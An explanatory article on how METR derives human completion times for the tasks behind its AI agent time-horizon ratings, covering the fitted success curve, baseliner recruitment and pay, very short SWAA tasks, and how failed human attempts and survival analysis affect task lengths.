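# How human completion times are measured for AI agent tasks

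## What human completion times are used for

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line and a file system, that let it work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers often describe an agent's capability by how long the tasks it can do would take a skilled person, such as ten minutes or a working day. The best-known ratings of this kind come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Every such rating requires a human completion time for each task in the test.

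In METR's munge_data task, the agent gets example files in two data formats and has to write a Python script that converts one into the other, working out the conversion rules from the examples. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, gives the human time for this task as 56 minutes. Researchers use this time to rate the task's difficulty, not to limit how long the agent can take, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people do. On the same scale, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script is rated at 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation at 9 minutes, and making a trading program run 30 times faster on a graphics processor at 8 hours. Researchers call the human time assigned to a task its *task length*.

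### The curve and the time horizon

To rate an agent, METR runs it several times on every task (about eight times in the 2025 paper), counts each attempt as a success or a failure, and fits a curve through the results:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task length and h is the agent's 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which the curve gives the agent an even chance of success. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It equals one half when x is 0, which happens when t equals h. Because of the logarithms, only the ratio of h to t matters, so going from a 5-minute task to a 10-minute one lowers an agent's odds by the same factor as going from 5 hours to 10. The steepness of the curve is β. An agent with a high β succeeds at nearly everything shorter than its horizon and fails at nearly everything longer, while a low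 β means its chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each agent, choosing the pair of values that makes the observed successes and failures most likely.

For example, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon (the task length at which the curve stands at 80%) of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. The horizon for any success level p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), and β is about 0.585. For the 56-minute conversion script, log(289/56) is 1.64, which multiplied by β gives 0.96, and σ(0.96) is 0.72. The curve therefore gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 72% chance of success on that task and, by the same arithmetic, a 43% chance on an 8-hour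 task. With this β, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third.

The 72% is an average over tasks of about that length and a poor guide to any particular one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current ratings, illustrates this with GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at roughly a third and failed every time at another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. Agents can also complete some tasks longer than their horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes and still completed several tasks of more than 4 hours. The horizon is therefore not the longest task an agent can do, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way alongside a correct account of the curve.

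In the formula, METR fits h and β but treats t as a known number. METR's published margins of error are wide even without accounting for error in t. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and one of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) on the limits of the metric, had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR computes these intervals by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and the agents' attempts at random. It does not redraw the human times, so any error in t affects the horizon without being reflected in the interval. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) lists noise in the task lengths as a source of uncertainty that the model leaves out.

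METR uses the time horizons of successive models to calculate a *doubling time*, the period in which the time horizon of the best models doubles. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Over that time the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or between eleven and twelve doublings. The doubling time depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to about 230, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) wrote that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

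METR has warned on its ratings page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Why human time

Psychologists who design tests put people and questions on one scale with a standard method called item response theory. It estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together, from the test results alone. Kwa and colleagues used its logistic curve but replaced the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete the task. An agent's rating therefore doesn't depend on how other agents did, and it is given in minutes or hours instead of as an abstract score.

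The idea of rating AI by human time is older than the paper by Kwa and colleagues, which cites three predecessors. In 2020 reports, Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra related the computing power needed to train a model to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks it would have to do to transform society. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) came closer to the present use by proposing to rate general AI by the length of time over which it outperforms most human experts at most tasks. Ngo's "1-month AGI" does better than most knowledgeable people who are given a month of working hours (167 by METR's count) for the same task. METR added the timing of people and the curve that relates their times to the success rates of actual agents.

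Some critics dispute that human time can stand in for difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the graph's premise flawed because it defines a problem's difficulty by how long an expert takes to solve it. On METR's own tasks, the premise holds up fairly well on average. The logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates across all the models in the 2025 paper. But while human time is a usable unit of difficulty within one field, it is misleading across fields. A METR follow-up found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceive images poorly.

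### Measured and estimated times

For most of its tasks, METR gets t by paying skilled professionals to attempt the task and timing them. Each recorded attempt is a *baseline*, and the person who makes it is a *baseliner*. A *measured time* is a task length that researchers compute from baselines.

When several baseliners succeed at the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms and converting back. If one person needs 30 minutes for a task and another needs 120, the arithmetic mean is 75 minutes and the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes. A single very slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than the arithmetic mean. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because human times for a task spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic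 scale, and because it predicted the agents' results better. According to METR, using the arithmetic mean would have raised the averages by about 25%.

Some tasks have no usable human attempt because nobody tried them or nobody who tried succeeded. A METR researcher then gives the task an *estimated time* based on judgment, sometimes after consulting an expert. In the 2025 paper, 21 of 169 tasks had estimated times. The researchers had some evidence for these estimates, such as how long a colleague had taken to check that the task worked, or the measured times of similar tasks. The fit uses estimated times as t in the formula, exactly as it uses measured ones.

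Outside METR, ratings by human time often rely entirely on estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for the company's own agents on research tasks, grouped by how many hours OpenAI estimates a human would need. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies a METR-style analysis to a different benchmark, uses a language model's estimates of human times.

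### Whose time

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues wanted the time of a "domain knowledgeable human (without task-specific context)", meaning someone who knows the field but not the project. By context they mean information that experienced employees draw on but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack, such as memory of earlier bugs in the same software. On its ratings page, METR advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in 2 hours. The comparison is with someone who lacks context because the agent lacks it too. METR writes its tasks to be self-contained so that neither the human nor the agent has to know more than the instructions supply.

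The people METR recruits fit this description only roughly. Kwa and colleagues believe their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the task lengths shorter than an average engineer's times. But the task lengths are longer than an ordinary employee's times because the baseliners have much less context than an employee does.

The same task can have two very different completion times, both of them correct. For example, a graph-drawing program in METR's own analysis software stopped with an error because it could not find the path for the image it was supposed to save. A *maintainer*, a developer who works regularly on the codebase, fixed the bug in 5 minutes. A *contractor*, a skilled outside developer who had never worked on that codebase, took 81 minutes. METR's staff reviewed both repairs as they would any proposed change to the code and gave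 both full marks. The bug can therefore be counted as a 5-minute task or an 81-minute task, which on the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 correspond to a 91% and a 68% chance of success, respectively.

Familiarity with the code is not the only thing that could have affected the contractor's time. Baseliners on METR's internal issues often did not know the tools and techniques used there, and some had to learn what DVC was (it runs the steps of METR's analysis). A contractor who had used DVC elsewhere would probably have been faster without knowing any more about METR's code. Permission to use an AI assistant might also have shortened the work, and METR's rules on this differ between tasks. On most of its longer tasks, METR discarded attempts in which the baseliner had used forbidden AI tools, but it allowed such tools on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The times in *WeirdML Time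 Horizons* are meant to be those of a median AI researcher working without AI help. The analysis points out that people finish sooner with AI help, so the same agent gets a shorter horizon if the times come from people who had it.

The standard of success also affects completion times, because it determines when the clock stops. In METR's marking scheme for the internal issues, 1.0 meant that a maintainer could accept the change as is, and 0.75 meant that it was acceptable despite small flaws. A contractor who aimed only for 0.75 might have submitted the work earlier. Most of METR's other tasks have no human reviewer, and the baseliner works until a program confirms that the solution reaches a target score. METR acknowledges that such conventions involve judgment calls, which could shift horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, but holds that consistency mattered more than any single choice.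 Consistency supports comparisons between agents on METR's own tasks, but not comparisons with OpenAI's hours or WeirdML's, where someone else made the judgment calls.

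## METR's paid baseliners for software tasks

Most of METR's measured times for tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. According to *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses HCAST's public tasks, the collection has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks. The public ones include building a simple web server, breaking into a practice system through its database, and altering pictures slightly so that an image classifier mislabels them. Kwa and colleagues expect that people with a few years of professional experience in the right field can do most of the HCAST tasks, which METR did not try to make as hard as possible.

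### From recruitment to a recorded time

METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's essay in the AI publication Transformer, cites METR's HCAST paper for this and gives the number of baseliners as 140. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues report that the baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average, and that the software engineers had more than those in machine learning and cybersecurity.

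METR's staff then match people to tasks by hand. In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, HCAST's lead author, explained that METR looks for people with a reasonable amount of expertise in the task's field rather than picking people at random, because most people would never do such tasks at work. The match sometimes fails. A baseliner may never have used a tool that the task depends on, and METR's HCAST paper, as Witkin quotes it, describes some tasks as "only loosely aligned" with the baseliner's expertise.

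Filan raised a difficulty with timing only qualified people. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation can do it in about the time most people take to multiply 67 by 34 by hand. The two tasks therefore get the same length, although far fewer people can do the first. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Other benchmarks already test rare knowledge, and he hopes that human time more closely reflects the number of actions a task requires. By that standard, using a baseliner who is poorly matched to the task makes the measurement somewhat less accurate, because it then includes time spent looking up what a specialist already knows.

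Baseliners work in the same computer environment as the AI agents, on an open-source testing platform called Vivaria, and generally get the same instructions and tools. The instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, often with code, data or documentation attached. METR asks baseliners to finish as quickly as possible. They may not use AI tools on HCAST tasks, and METR records their screens and audio to check for cheating.

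A program scores each result between 0 and 1, and many tasks allow only a 0 or a 1. For the others, METR sets a target score that baseliners and agents must both reach to succeed. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the durations of successful baseline attempts and leaves out failed ones. Kwa and colleagues give no rule for breaks in their appendix on baselining. If the clock keeps running during breaks, the times for the longest tasks are the most inflated, since few people take a break during a ten-minute task.

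### Pay and speed

Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. As Witkin reports the rules, anyone who succeeded at a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on it. The fastest baseliner received a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. For example, take a baseliner on $80 an hour and a task on which the average is 3 hours:

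| Outcome | Wage | Success bonus | Speed bonus | Total | Per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 2 hours, fastest | $160 | $120 | $240 | $520 | $260 |
| Succeeds in 2 hours, not fastest | $160 | $120 | $0 | $280 | $140 |
| Succeeds in 4 hours, not fastest | $320 | $120 | $0 | $440 | $110 |
| Gives up after 2 hours | $160 | $0 | $0 | $160 | $80 |

Witkin objects that paying people by the hour is the worst way to measure how long they take. He argues that the average baseliner still earned more by going slowly, because only the fastest person got the speed bonus. This is true of a single task. In the example, someone with no chance of being fastest earns $160 more by taking 4 hours than by taking 2. But the slower baseliner earns less per hour, so going slowly makes financial sense only for someone with no other task to move on to and no better use for the time.

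Baseliners apparently did have other tasks to move on to, since Kwa and colleagues write that their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so that they could start a task with higher expected earnings. Rein likewise told Filan that a bonus for success gives people a reason to abandon tasks they might fail. The speed bonus was also easier to win than Witkin suggests, because each task had about four successful baseliners and one of them got it. In the example, finishing half an hour sooner costs a baseliner $40 in wages, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning the $240 bonus by more than about 17 percentage points. Baseliners who were already among the quickest therefore had much more reason to hurry than slow ones.

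The hourly wage probably lengthened some attempts, but the bonuses and the supply of other tasks gave baseliners reasons to finish sooner. The pay rules alone don't show which effect was larger. METR could find out by paying some baseliners by the hour and others a fixed fee for the same tasks, but a fixed fee would make quitting a hard task even more attractive.

The people who supplied tasks had a plainer incentive to report long times. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the pseudonymous abstractapplic (2025) describes contributing one task. The contributor had to recruit and manage a playtester to try the task, and the more hours the playtester reported, the more both were paid. The contributor vouches for both of them but is uneasy that METR had to trust them. No baseliner succeeded at the task, so METR based its time estimate mainly on the playtester's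 hours. In METR's data, the easy version is listed at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours, which cannot both be right.

This incentive can only push times upwards, but it applies only to estimated times, not to those of the paid baseliners. When abstractapplic repeated METR's analysis without the tasks with estimated times, the trend in time horizons hardly changed, possibly because most of those tasks were too hard for any agent at the time.

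### The number of baselines and their cost

METR's two papers give different totals because they cover different sets of tasks. The HCAST paper reports 563 baselines and over 1,500 hours for all 189 HCAST tasks. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours, but only 97 of their tasks came from HCAST. The others were the machine-learning tasks of RE-Bench and a set of tasks lasting a few seconds each, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions). Of their baselines, 558 were for HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and 249 were for SWAA tasks. The 558 is close to the HCAST paper's 563 only by coincidence, since it covers about half of the HCAST tasks plus RE-Bench. RE-Bench helps to explain the larger number of hours, because its participants had 8 hours for each attempt.

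In their section on baselining, Kwa and colleagues count 169 tasks, 148 of which have human baselines. The number of attempts behind these baselines is less clear. In the main text they report 286 successes among 558 attempts from HCAST and RE-Bench, but in the appendix they report the same 286 successes among about 460 attempts on HCAST tasks. The difference of roughly 100 may consist of RE-Bench attempts, which had no pass mark because participants tried to score as high as they could.

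HCAST tasks with measured times have nearly four successful baselines each on average. Witkin gets about three because he divides the 286 successful baselines by all 97 HCAST tasks, including 21 that have only estimated times. He adds that easy tasks probably had more successful baselines than hard ones. Each baseliner attempted about four tasks on average.

More baselines would have been expensive. In a comment on abstractapplic's post, Thomas Kwa wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, and more on the infrastructure for it and on bounties for tasks. If that sum paid for all 558 HCAST and RE-Bench attempts, each cost about $270, and each of the 286 usable times cost more than $500. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it would have taken four times as many baselines and cost about $600,000 in total at the same rate.

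Rein told Filan that an agent's attempt at one of the longer tasks cost at least ten times less than paying a person with the relevant expertise. METR can afford to repeat every agent's attempt several times, while many human times come from only a handful of people. Cost also influenced the design of the tasks. Very few penalize a single mistake, partly because this made human baselines cheaper to collect, according to Kwa and colleagues.

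### Timing tasks that take seconds

METR created SWAA because HCAST's shortest tasks take about a minute, which is too long for the earliest language models. In another comment on abstractapplic's post, METR's Megan Kinniment described an early graph that used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of each other. Extending its trend by one year gave a time horizon between 30 minutes and 2 years. SWAA's tasks take a few seconds, so METR could include models back to GPT-2 in 2019 and fit the trend over six years.

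Each of the 66 SWAA tasks is a single step from a software developer's work. Some are multiple-choice questions, such as which file probably contains a password or which team should investigate an alert. In others, the person completes one word of code or does simple arithmetic. METR prepared 71 tasks without checking how any model did on them, then removed those that more than one baseliner failed. In his comment on abstractapplic's post, Kwa said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written many of the SWAA tasks.

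For these tasks, METR used its own employees instead of outside baseliners, and a purpose-built web application instead of Vivaria. The timer started once the person had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. On multiple-choice questions they could choose only once, which prevented them from guessing until they were right. On the other tasks they could keep trying until they got it right or skipped the question. METR collected four timings for each multiple-choice task and three for each of the others. Of the 249 attempts, 236 succeeded.

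The usual setup would have made these measurements unusable. Kwa and colleagues estimate that it adds seconds to tens of seconds of timing overhead. An extra 10 seconds makes a 3-second task more than four times as long but adds only 0.3% to the 56-minute data-conversion script. The effect on the fitted curve depends only on the ratio of measured time to actual time.

Even with the special timer, people must spend much of a 3-second task reading the question and clicking an answer. For example, someone who knows what a shell script is can pick one out of four file names with almost no further thought. The SWAA times therefore depend partly on how fast METR's employees read. METR argues that the times are precise enough because the long-run trend is much the same whether GPT-2's time horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds. That sixfold range is about two and a half of the eleven to twelve doublings between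 GPT-2 and o3. This uncertainty is tolerable for a six-year trend, but it makes the time horizons of the earliest models very rough.

Reading time is also a problem for the shorter HCAST tasks, where the measured time does include reading the instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so the work itself in a 10-minute baseline might have taken 2.5 to 7.5 minutes. Witkin cites this as evidence that the human times are inflated. He is right about short tasks if the times are meant to reflect only the difficulty of the work, but the same overhead is a much smaller share of a task that takes several hours.

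### The objection to the sample

Witkin's main objection is that about three people per task, drawn from METR's own circle, are not enough to generalise to all software engineers, let alone all humans. METR gave Transformer no comment before the essay appeared. In January 2026, METR published a note by one of the horizon paper's main authors that addresses some of the same issues without mentioning Witkin. The author concedes that the tasks with baselines have few of them, but defends this on the grounds that adding random error to the human times had minimal effect on the results. The author also expects that even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, though this defends the trend and not any single model's time horizon.

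A small sample makes times less precise, but does not in itself make them too long or too short. If skilled people typically differ from the average by a factor of 2 on a given task, the geometric mean of four people's times would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. Over dozens of tasks these errors partly cancel out, though less than they would if every attempt came from a different person, since one slow baseliner raises the times for several tasks. Standard statistical models can account for this by estimating each person's speed separately, so Witkin's claim that reusing the same people makes it impossible to calculate proper confidence intervals is too strong. However, these models cannot correct for METR's recruitment through its own contacts.

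Recruiting through contacts probably made the times shorter than those of average engineers, since METR's employees know many capable people and most of the baseliners attended leading universities. Shorter baseline times also shorten the agents' time horizons, which is the opposite of the inflation that Witkin alleges. The times are still longer than the very best engineers would need, and METR concedes that employees of AI companies would be faster.

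Witkin argues that the times are inflated mainly because the baseliners lacked relevant expertise. His strongest evidence is that METR's own engineers resolved issues in METR's code 5 to 18 times faster than baseliners did. But this compares people who know a codebase with people who have never seen it, and a random sample of engineers would not have known METR's code either. METR says its baseliners' lack of context probably makes its task lengths too long for experts. The recordings suggest another, smaller source of inflation. Baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to set up port forwarding (passing network traffic from one machine to another).

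The two sides disagree most sharply about long tasks. Witkin argues that engineers with the right speciality would reduce completion times far more on long tasks than on short ones, which can't get much faster. If so, METR has overstated the horizons of recent models more than those of early ones, and the true doubling time is longer than METR reports. Kwa and colleagues expect the opposite error on long tasks. Often more than half of the attempts at such a task failed, and METR averages only the successes, so the recorded times may be too short. METR would then have understated the pace of progress. Both effects could be present at once. Timing specialists on HCAST's longest tasks would show how large Witkin's effect is, but measuring the other effect requires a way to use the failed attempts.

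## Failed and abandoned attempts in METR's data

In METR's 2025 paper, 286 of the 558 human baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues found that even on HCAST alone, more than a third of the attempts produced no usable time. People gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time, and METR discarded some attempts for breaking its rules.

The time people spend on failed attempts does not affect a task's length. If one baseliner finishes in 3 hours and three others give up, the task length is 3 hours, the same as if all four had finished in 3 hours. METR's current collection has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), experts set the lengths of 29% of these tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded. For the 2025 paper, METR made sure that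 at least one person had completed each task, so even the tasks that every baseliner failed are possible. METR left many of these completed attempts out of the baselines because its own staff had made them or the conditions had been different.

Each failure by an agent lowers its success rate and so shortens its time horizon, while a person's failure does not change the task length.

### Why METR leaves them out

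Part of METR's reason is practical. To make full use of failures, Kwa and colleagues would have wanted a separate curve for each task showing how a person's chance of success grows with time spent, but four attempts per task are far too few to estimate one.

Kwa and colleagues also argue that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. Some lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because of interruptions or boredom, and reviewers saw people abandon tasks that seemed within their abilities. They put "a substantial fraction" of the failures in this group but give no number. METR added to these failures because it needed successful attempts, so it encouraged baseliners to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, and its pay scheme rewarded them for moving on.

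Excluding people who lack the relevant expertise makes sense if task length is meant to measure how long someone who knows the field would take. But METR's rule excludes them only when they fail. If a baseliner with the wrong background succeeds slowly, that time still counts toward the average. This raises task lengths, which partly offsets the rule's main effect of lowering them.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the main effect and expect it to be largest where people fail for reasons that would also stop a model, such as on tasks that require guessing. Suppose a task has two plausible approaches and only one works. People who pick the right one finish quickly and set the task length, because the data excludes those who pick the wrong one and give up. An agent that picks the wrong one is then recorded as failing a short task.

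### The eight-hour limit

The HCAST contributor abstractapplic argues that three features of the process together make difficult tasks look shorter than they are. Baseliners could drop a task when they were making no progress, METR stopped most attempts at around eight hours, and it averaged only the successes. An attempt that would have taken 12 hours therefore almost always counts as a failure and is left out of the average.

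A footnote to the post compares two hypothetical tasks. People need 1 to 10 hours for one and 1 to 100 hours for the other, with every time in each range equally likely. If both tasks have a measured time, the two times will be about the same, because only people who need less than 8 hours can finish either task. METR's geometric mean would be about 4 hours for each. Without the limit, it would be 4.8 hours for the easier task and 39 hours for the harder one, about ten times the measured figure.

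Counting the failures would have distinguished the two tasks. About 78% of people finish the easier task within 8 hours, but only 7% finish the harder one. With four baseliners, the harder task has a 25% chance of getting even one success. Without a success, its time would be estimated instead. The estimate could be far too long or too short, but it would not be an average over the few fastest people. The bias in measured times is therefore most severe for tasks that barely got a successful baseline.

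In the original version of the post, abstractapplic used only the HCAST tasks that METR had kept fully private, and calculated that AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2039, or in mid-2032 going by the trend since GPT-4o. Megan Kinniment of METR pointed out that this choice removed all the tasks of under a minute, the only ones that models from before 2023 could do, and so left about two years of data instead of six. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, calculated that it made the margin of error on the trend about seven times as wide as in the paper. abstractapplic then restored the short tasks, which changed the dates to mid-2030 and mid-2029. abstractapplic had also mistaken METR's month of 167 working hours for a calendar month of 730 hours, though this made little difference. Neither METR researcher disputed the argument about failed attempts, and abstractapplic did not withdraw it.

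Kwa and colleagues think progress may look slower than it is because the measured times for long tasks are too short. abstractapplic worries instead that times are too short for the measured tasks, which tend to be easier, and too long for the estimated ones, which tend to be harder. That would stretch the scale and make progress look too fast. This effect depends on the estimates being too long, but removing them from the 2025 data hardly changed the trend.

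### Counting a failure as a minimum time

Survival analysis is a standard statistical method for using observations that end too early. It models the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown, when some cases are *censored*, meaning that observation stopped before the event happened. For example, *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026) keeps all 299 of its patients in the survival models and counts those with no recorded death as having survived at least until their last follow-up. Dropping them would make heart failure look deadlier than it is, much as dropping failed baselines makes tasks look shorter.

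For tasks, the event is a successful solution. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two succeed, after 2 and 4 hours, and two stop without success, after 5 and 8 hours. The successful attempts took 3 hours on average. But the other two people worked longer than that without finishing, so 3 hours is too short an average for all four.

The simplest model for this assumes that completion times follow an exponential distribution with some mean m. The chance that a person is still working after t hours is then e^(−t/m), and the probability density of finishing at exactly t hours is (1/m)e^(−t/m). Each success contributes the second expression to the likelihood and each censored attempt the first:

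L(m) = (1/m)e^(−2/m) × (1/m)e^(−4/m) × e^(−5/m) × e^(−8/m) = e^(−19/m)/m²

This is largest when m = 19/2, or 9.5 hours, which is more than three times the mean of the successes alone. In general, the estimate is the total time everyone spent divided by the number of people who succeeded.

The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the expected remaining time is 9.5 hours however long someone has already worked. On average, the person who stopped after 5 hours would have finished after 14.5, and the one who stopped after 8 would have finished after 17.5. The average of 2, 4, 14.5 and 17.5 is 9.5, which matches the estimated mean.

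METR's task lengths are geometric means, so including the failures makes less difference than the gap between 3 and 9.5 hours suggests. METR would take the geometric mean of 2 and 4 hours, which is 2.8 hours. Exponential times with a mean of 9.5 hours have a geometric mean of 5.3 hours, so the failures raise the task length by a factor of 1.9. The exponential model is crude, since Kwa and colleagues found that human times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. But a log-normal model, which has that property, gives almost the same geometric mean, 5.5 hours, if people typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.

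In its January 2026 note on the limits of the metric, METR confirmed that treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours would increase the measured task lengths. The note doesn't include an estimate of the increase. In the exponential model, an increase is unavoidable because a failed attempt adds to the total time but not to the number of successes.

The increase is also larger for long tasks. If failed attempts last about as long as successful ones, the exponential model divides the mean time by the success rate. This makes the estimate 1.1 times as long for a task with a 90% success rate and 2.5 times as long for one with a 40% success rate. Since baseliners often failed more than half the time on METR's longer tasks, counting failures would lengthen the estimates most at the upper end of the scale, where the horizons of recent models lie.

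### Why people stopped

Survival analysis assumes that someone who stops after, say, 5 hours would have needed as much more time as anyone else still working at that point. METR's data may not satisfy this assumption.

The eight-hour limit meets this condition well because it stops everyone at the same point, however close they are to a solution. An interruption unrelated to the task also meets it. If all of METR's failures were of these kinds, the 9.5 hours in the example would be a fair estimate for the four people, though with a large random error because there are so few attempts.

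People who quit to earn more elsewhere are most likely to leave when they see a lot of work ahead, and the survival model cannot account for this. If a fifth person looked at the task for 10 minutes, decided that it would take days and left, the estimate would rise only from 9.5 to 9.6 hours. Survival analysis would then still underestimate task lengths, though by less than METR's method does.

A wrong answer can instead lead the model to overestimate the completion time. Someone who works for 5 hours and submits a program with one small bug might have needed only another 10 minutes to fix it. But the model adds 9.5 hours to that person's time, as it would for someone who had made no progress.

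Missing expertise is harder to deal with because the right treatment depends on whose time METR wants to measure. A web developer who stops after 8 hours on a cybersecurity task might need weeks of study to finish it. If METR wants the average for everyone it hired, even 9.5 hours would then be too low, but if it wants the average for people who know the field, the attempt shouldn't count. In the example, leaving out only the 8-hour attempt gives 11/2 = 5.5 hours, and leaving out only the 5-hour attempt gives 14/2 = 7 hours.

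METR therefore has good reasons not to treat every failure as censored, but those reasons don't justify ignoring every failure. If someone with the right background works steadily until the 8-hour limit without finishing, the task can take a skilled person more than 8 hours. METR recorded its baseliners' screens, so its staff could sort the failures by cause and count only those that are evidence about the task. The sorting would involve some guesswork, because the reviewers often couldn't tell why a person gave up.

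### A time horizon for people

Kwa and colleagues also used the failures to estimate a time horizon for people. An agent's time horizon is calculated from a curve fitted only to task lengths and a record of successes and failures, and METR has both for its human baseliners. They fitted the same curve to the baseliners' results and found a human 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours.

The baseliners' time horizon of 1.5 hours is surprisingly short. One would expect a person with x hours to work on a task to have a time horizon of about x hours, and METR paid its baseliners for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues noted that, taken at face value, the 1.5-hour figure would mean that the best models would overtake people in under 7 months. By the paper's figures, o3 had already done so, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

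They consider the human figure artificially low because so many of the failures resulted from the way METR paid people, and they caution that it is not directly comparable with models' time horizons. The curve supports this view. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 post, gives the human horizon more exactly as 98 minutes and estimates that each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the baseliners' odds of success by 0.38. With these values, the human success rate falls to 80% at a task length of only 8 minutes. The one in five experienced professionals who fail at that length are more likely to have misread the instructions, guessed too soon or moved on to something else than to have been unable to do a task that takes their colleagues 8 minutes.

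The 1.5-hour horizon therefore measures what METR's baseliners did in a single attempt, with a limit of about 8 hours and a financial reason to quit when a task went badly. It is not a ceiling on what people can do, since the same people would presumably have had a longer horizon with a higher time limit and a fixed reward for finishing.

The human curve is especially uncertain for long tasks. It puts the baseliners' success rate at 22% for a 16-hour task, but someone who has to stop after 8 hours can complete such a task only in half its rated time or less. In the other direction, selection raises the success rate, because a task has a measured time only if someone succeeded at it. With four attempts, the success rate on any such task is at least 25%.

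### Where the human and AI curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless proposes to use the human curve as the standard for AI. Its author objects that METR's 50% and 80% thresholds have no connection to how reliable people are. If people succeed less often as tasks get longer and harder, an AI system could outperform them at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon. By the post's estimate, METR's baseliners would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks, so there is little reason to require 50% from an AI system before calling it human-level. (The 3% is for a calendar month. For METR's 167 working hours, the same curve gives about 7%.)

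People regularly complete month-long projects, but according to the post, these often consist of many routine steps, whereas METR's longer tasks may also become harder in other ways. A month-long task that continued METR's trend might be more like proving a difficult theorem than building ordinary software. Nobody knows whether this is so, because METR's collection contains no month-long tasks.

The proposed measure is the task length at which the human and AI curves cross. Below it the agent is more reliable than the baseliners, and above it they are more reliable than the agent. If h and β are the horizon and steepness of each curve, with the subscript A for the agent and H for the humans, the curves cross at the length t* given by

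log t* = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the baseliners. But its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, so the baseliners do better on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours. At that length, both succeed roughly 36% of the time.

According to the post, this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% time horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued, the crossing point would reach one month in December 2026, and the 50% horizon would do so in November 2030.

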